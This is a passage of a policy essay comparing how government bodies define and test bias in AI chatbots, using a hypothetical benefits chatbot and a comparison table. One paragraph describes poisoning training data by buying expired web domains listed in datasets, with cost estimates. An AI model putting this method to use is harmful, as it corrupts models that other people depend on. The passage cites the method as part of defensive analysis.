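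But the government may still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it can suspend use of the model at any time. The GSA lists bias separately from ideological content, which suggests that it means something else by bias, perhaps group bias. Contractors would have trouble preparing for these tests because the government can set the criteria later. The budget office's memo also still applies, so an agency that uses the new clause may need to add terms on ideological neutrality.

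### One chatbot under four policies

Suppose a government department runs a chatbot that tells people how much they can claim in benefits. It might have any of three faults. It could overestimate everybody's entitlement by 5%. It could overestimate men's by 5% and underestimate women's by 5%. Or it could get the sums right but add praise for one party's welfare policy. The table shows how each policy would probably treat these faults.

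| Policy | Main sense of bias | Overestimates for everybody | Underestimates for women | Praise for a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners' advice | Statistical | Covered | Covered, if someone compares women with men | Covered only if it makes answers inaccurate |
| British institute's remit | Group bias, which it excludes | Outside its focus | Outside its focus | Outside its focus |
| CAISI's narrative test | Political, towards one foreign party | Not tested | Not tested | Tested only for the Chinese Communist Party |
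| White House memo | Political, plus factual accuracy | Covered | Covered as inaccuracy | Covered, most clearly if the developer intended it |

The second fault might cause women to miss out on money. Two of the policies would treat it as an error to correct, but none would address whether the department was discriminating. That question would fall to whoever enforces equality law.

### Should a security body handle bias?

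One argument for a narrow remit is that a specialist who spends a month on stereotypes in chatbots has less time for biological weapons, where one failure could kill a great many people. Another concerns the partners that security bodies work with. Kyle mentions the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the national security community, whose knowledge is hard to find elsewhere but of little help in judging a hiring tool. These are good reasons to give bias a small share of the budget, but they don't show that it should get none.

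Many security testers also know little about sampling, employment law or how prejudice works, and a bad bias test can do harm by clearing an unfair system. Governments could hire statisticians and social scientists for security bodies, but they could just as well hire them for an equality regulator, whose staff already know the law.

Political neutrality is a better argument for staying out, at least on political bias. If a body with links to the intelligence services graded chatbots on their political opinions, it could easily look like a censor, however careful it was. It would have to choose a standpoint, as Ozerov did, and a new government might choose another. Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to promote American products, which shows how quickly such a test can become part of a political argument.

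The same argument is weaker for group bias. NIST has published error rates for face recognition by sex, age and region of birth for years, without deciding how large a gap the law should allow. Measuring a disparity is separate from judging whether it is acceptable, and in the written statement, Kyle objects only to the judging.

A broader remit would help with causes that bias and attacks share. The NSA and its partners warn that third-party data may be wrong by accident or on purpose, and they recommend the same dataset check for both. Many web datasets are lists of links, so someone who buys the expired web addresses on a list can control what later users download from them. The agencies estimate that enough control to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. An investigator who finds a disparity in a model trained on such data can't know at the start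 whether sabotage or a bad sample caused it. If one agency may investigate only sabotage and another only bad samples, each will have only part of the evidence.

Agencies can also fail to tell each other about problems. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias in police face recognition long after police chiefs did. A strict division of remits makes such failures more likely unless somebody has a duty to pass results on.

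It seems reasonable to keep security bodies away from political opinions but let them compare how a model treats different groups when they are already testing it for other reasons. Getting access to an unreleased model is often the hard part, and an extra set of paired prompts would add little to the cost. The British institute could then send its figures to a regulator that can act on them, such as the ICO. The two programmes Kyle named would be less suitable because, by Kyle's account, neither can make a company fix its model.
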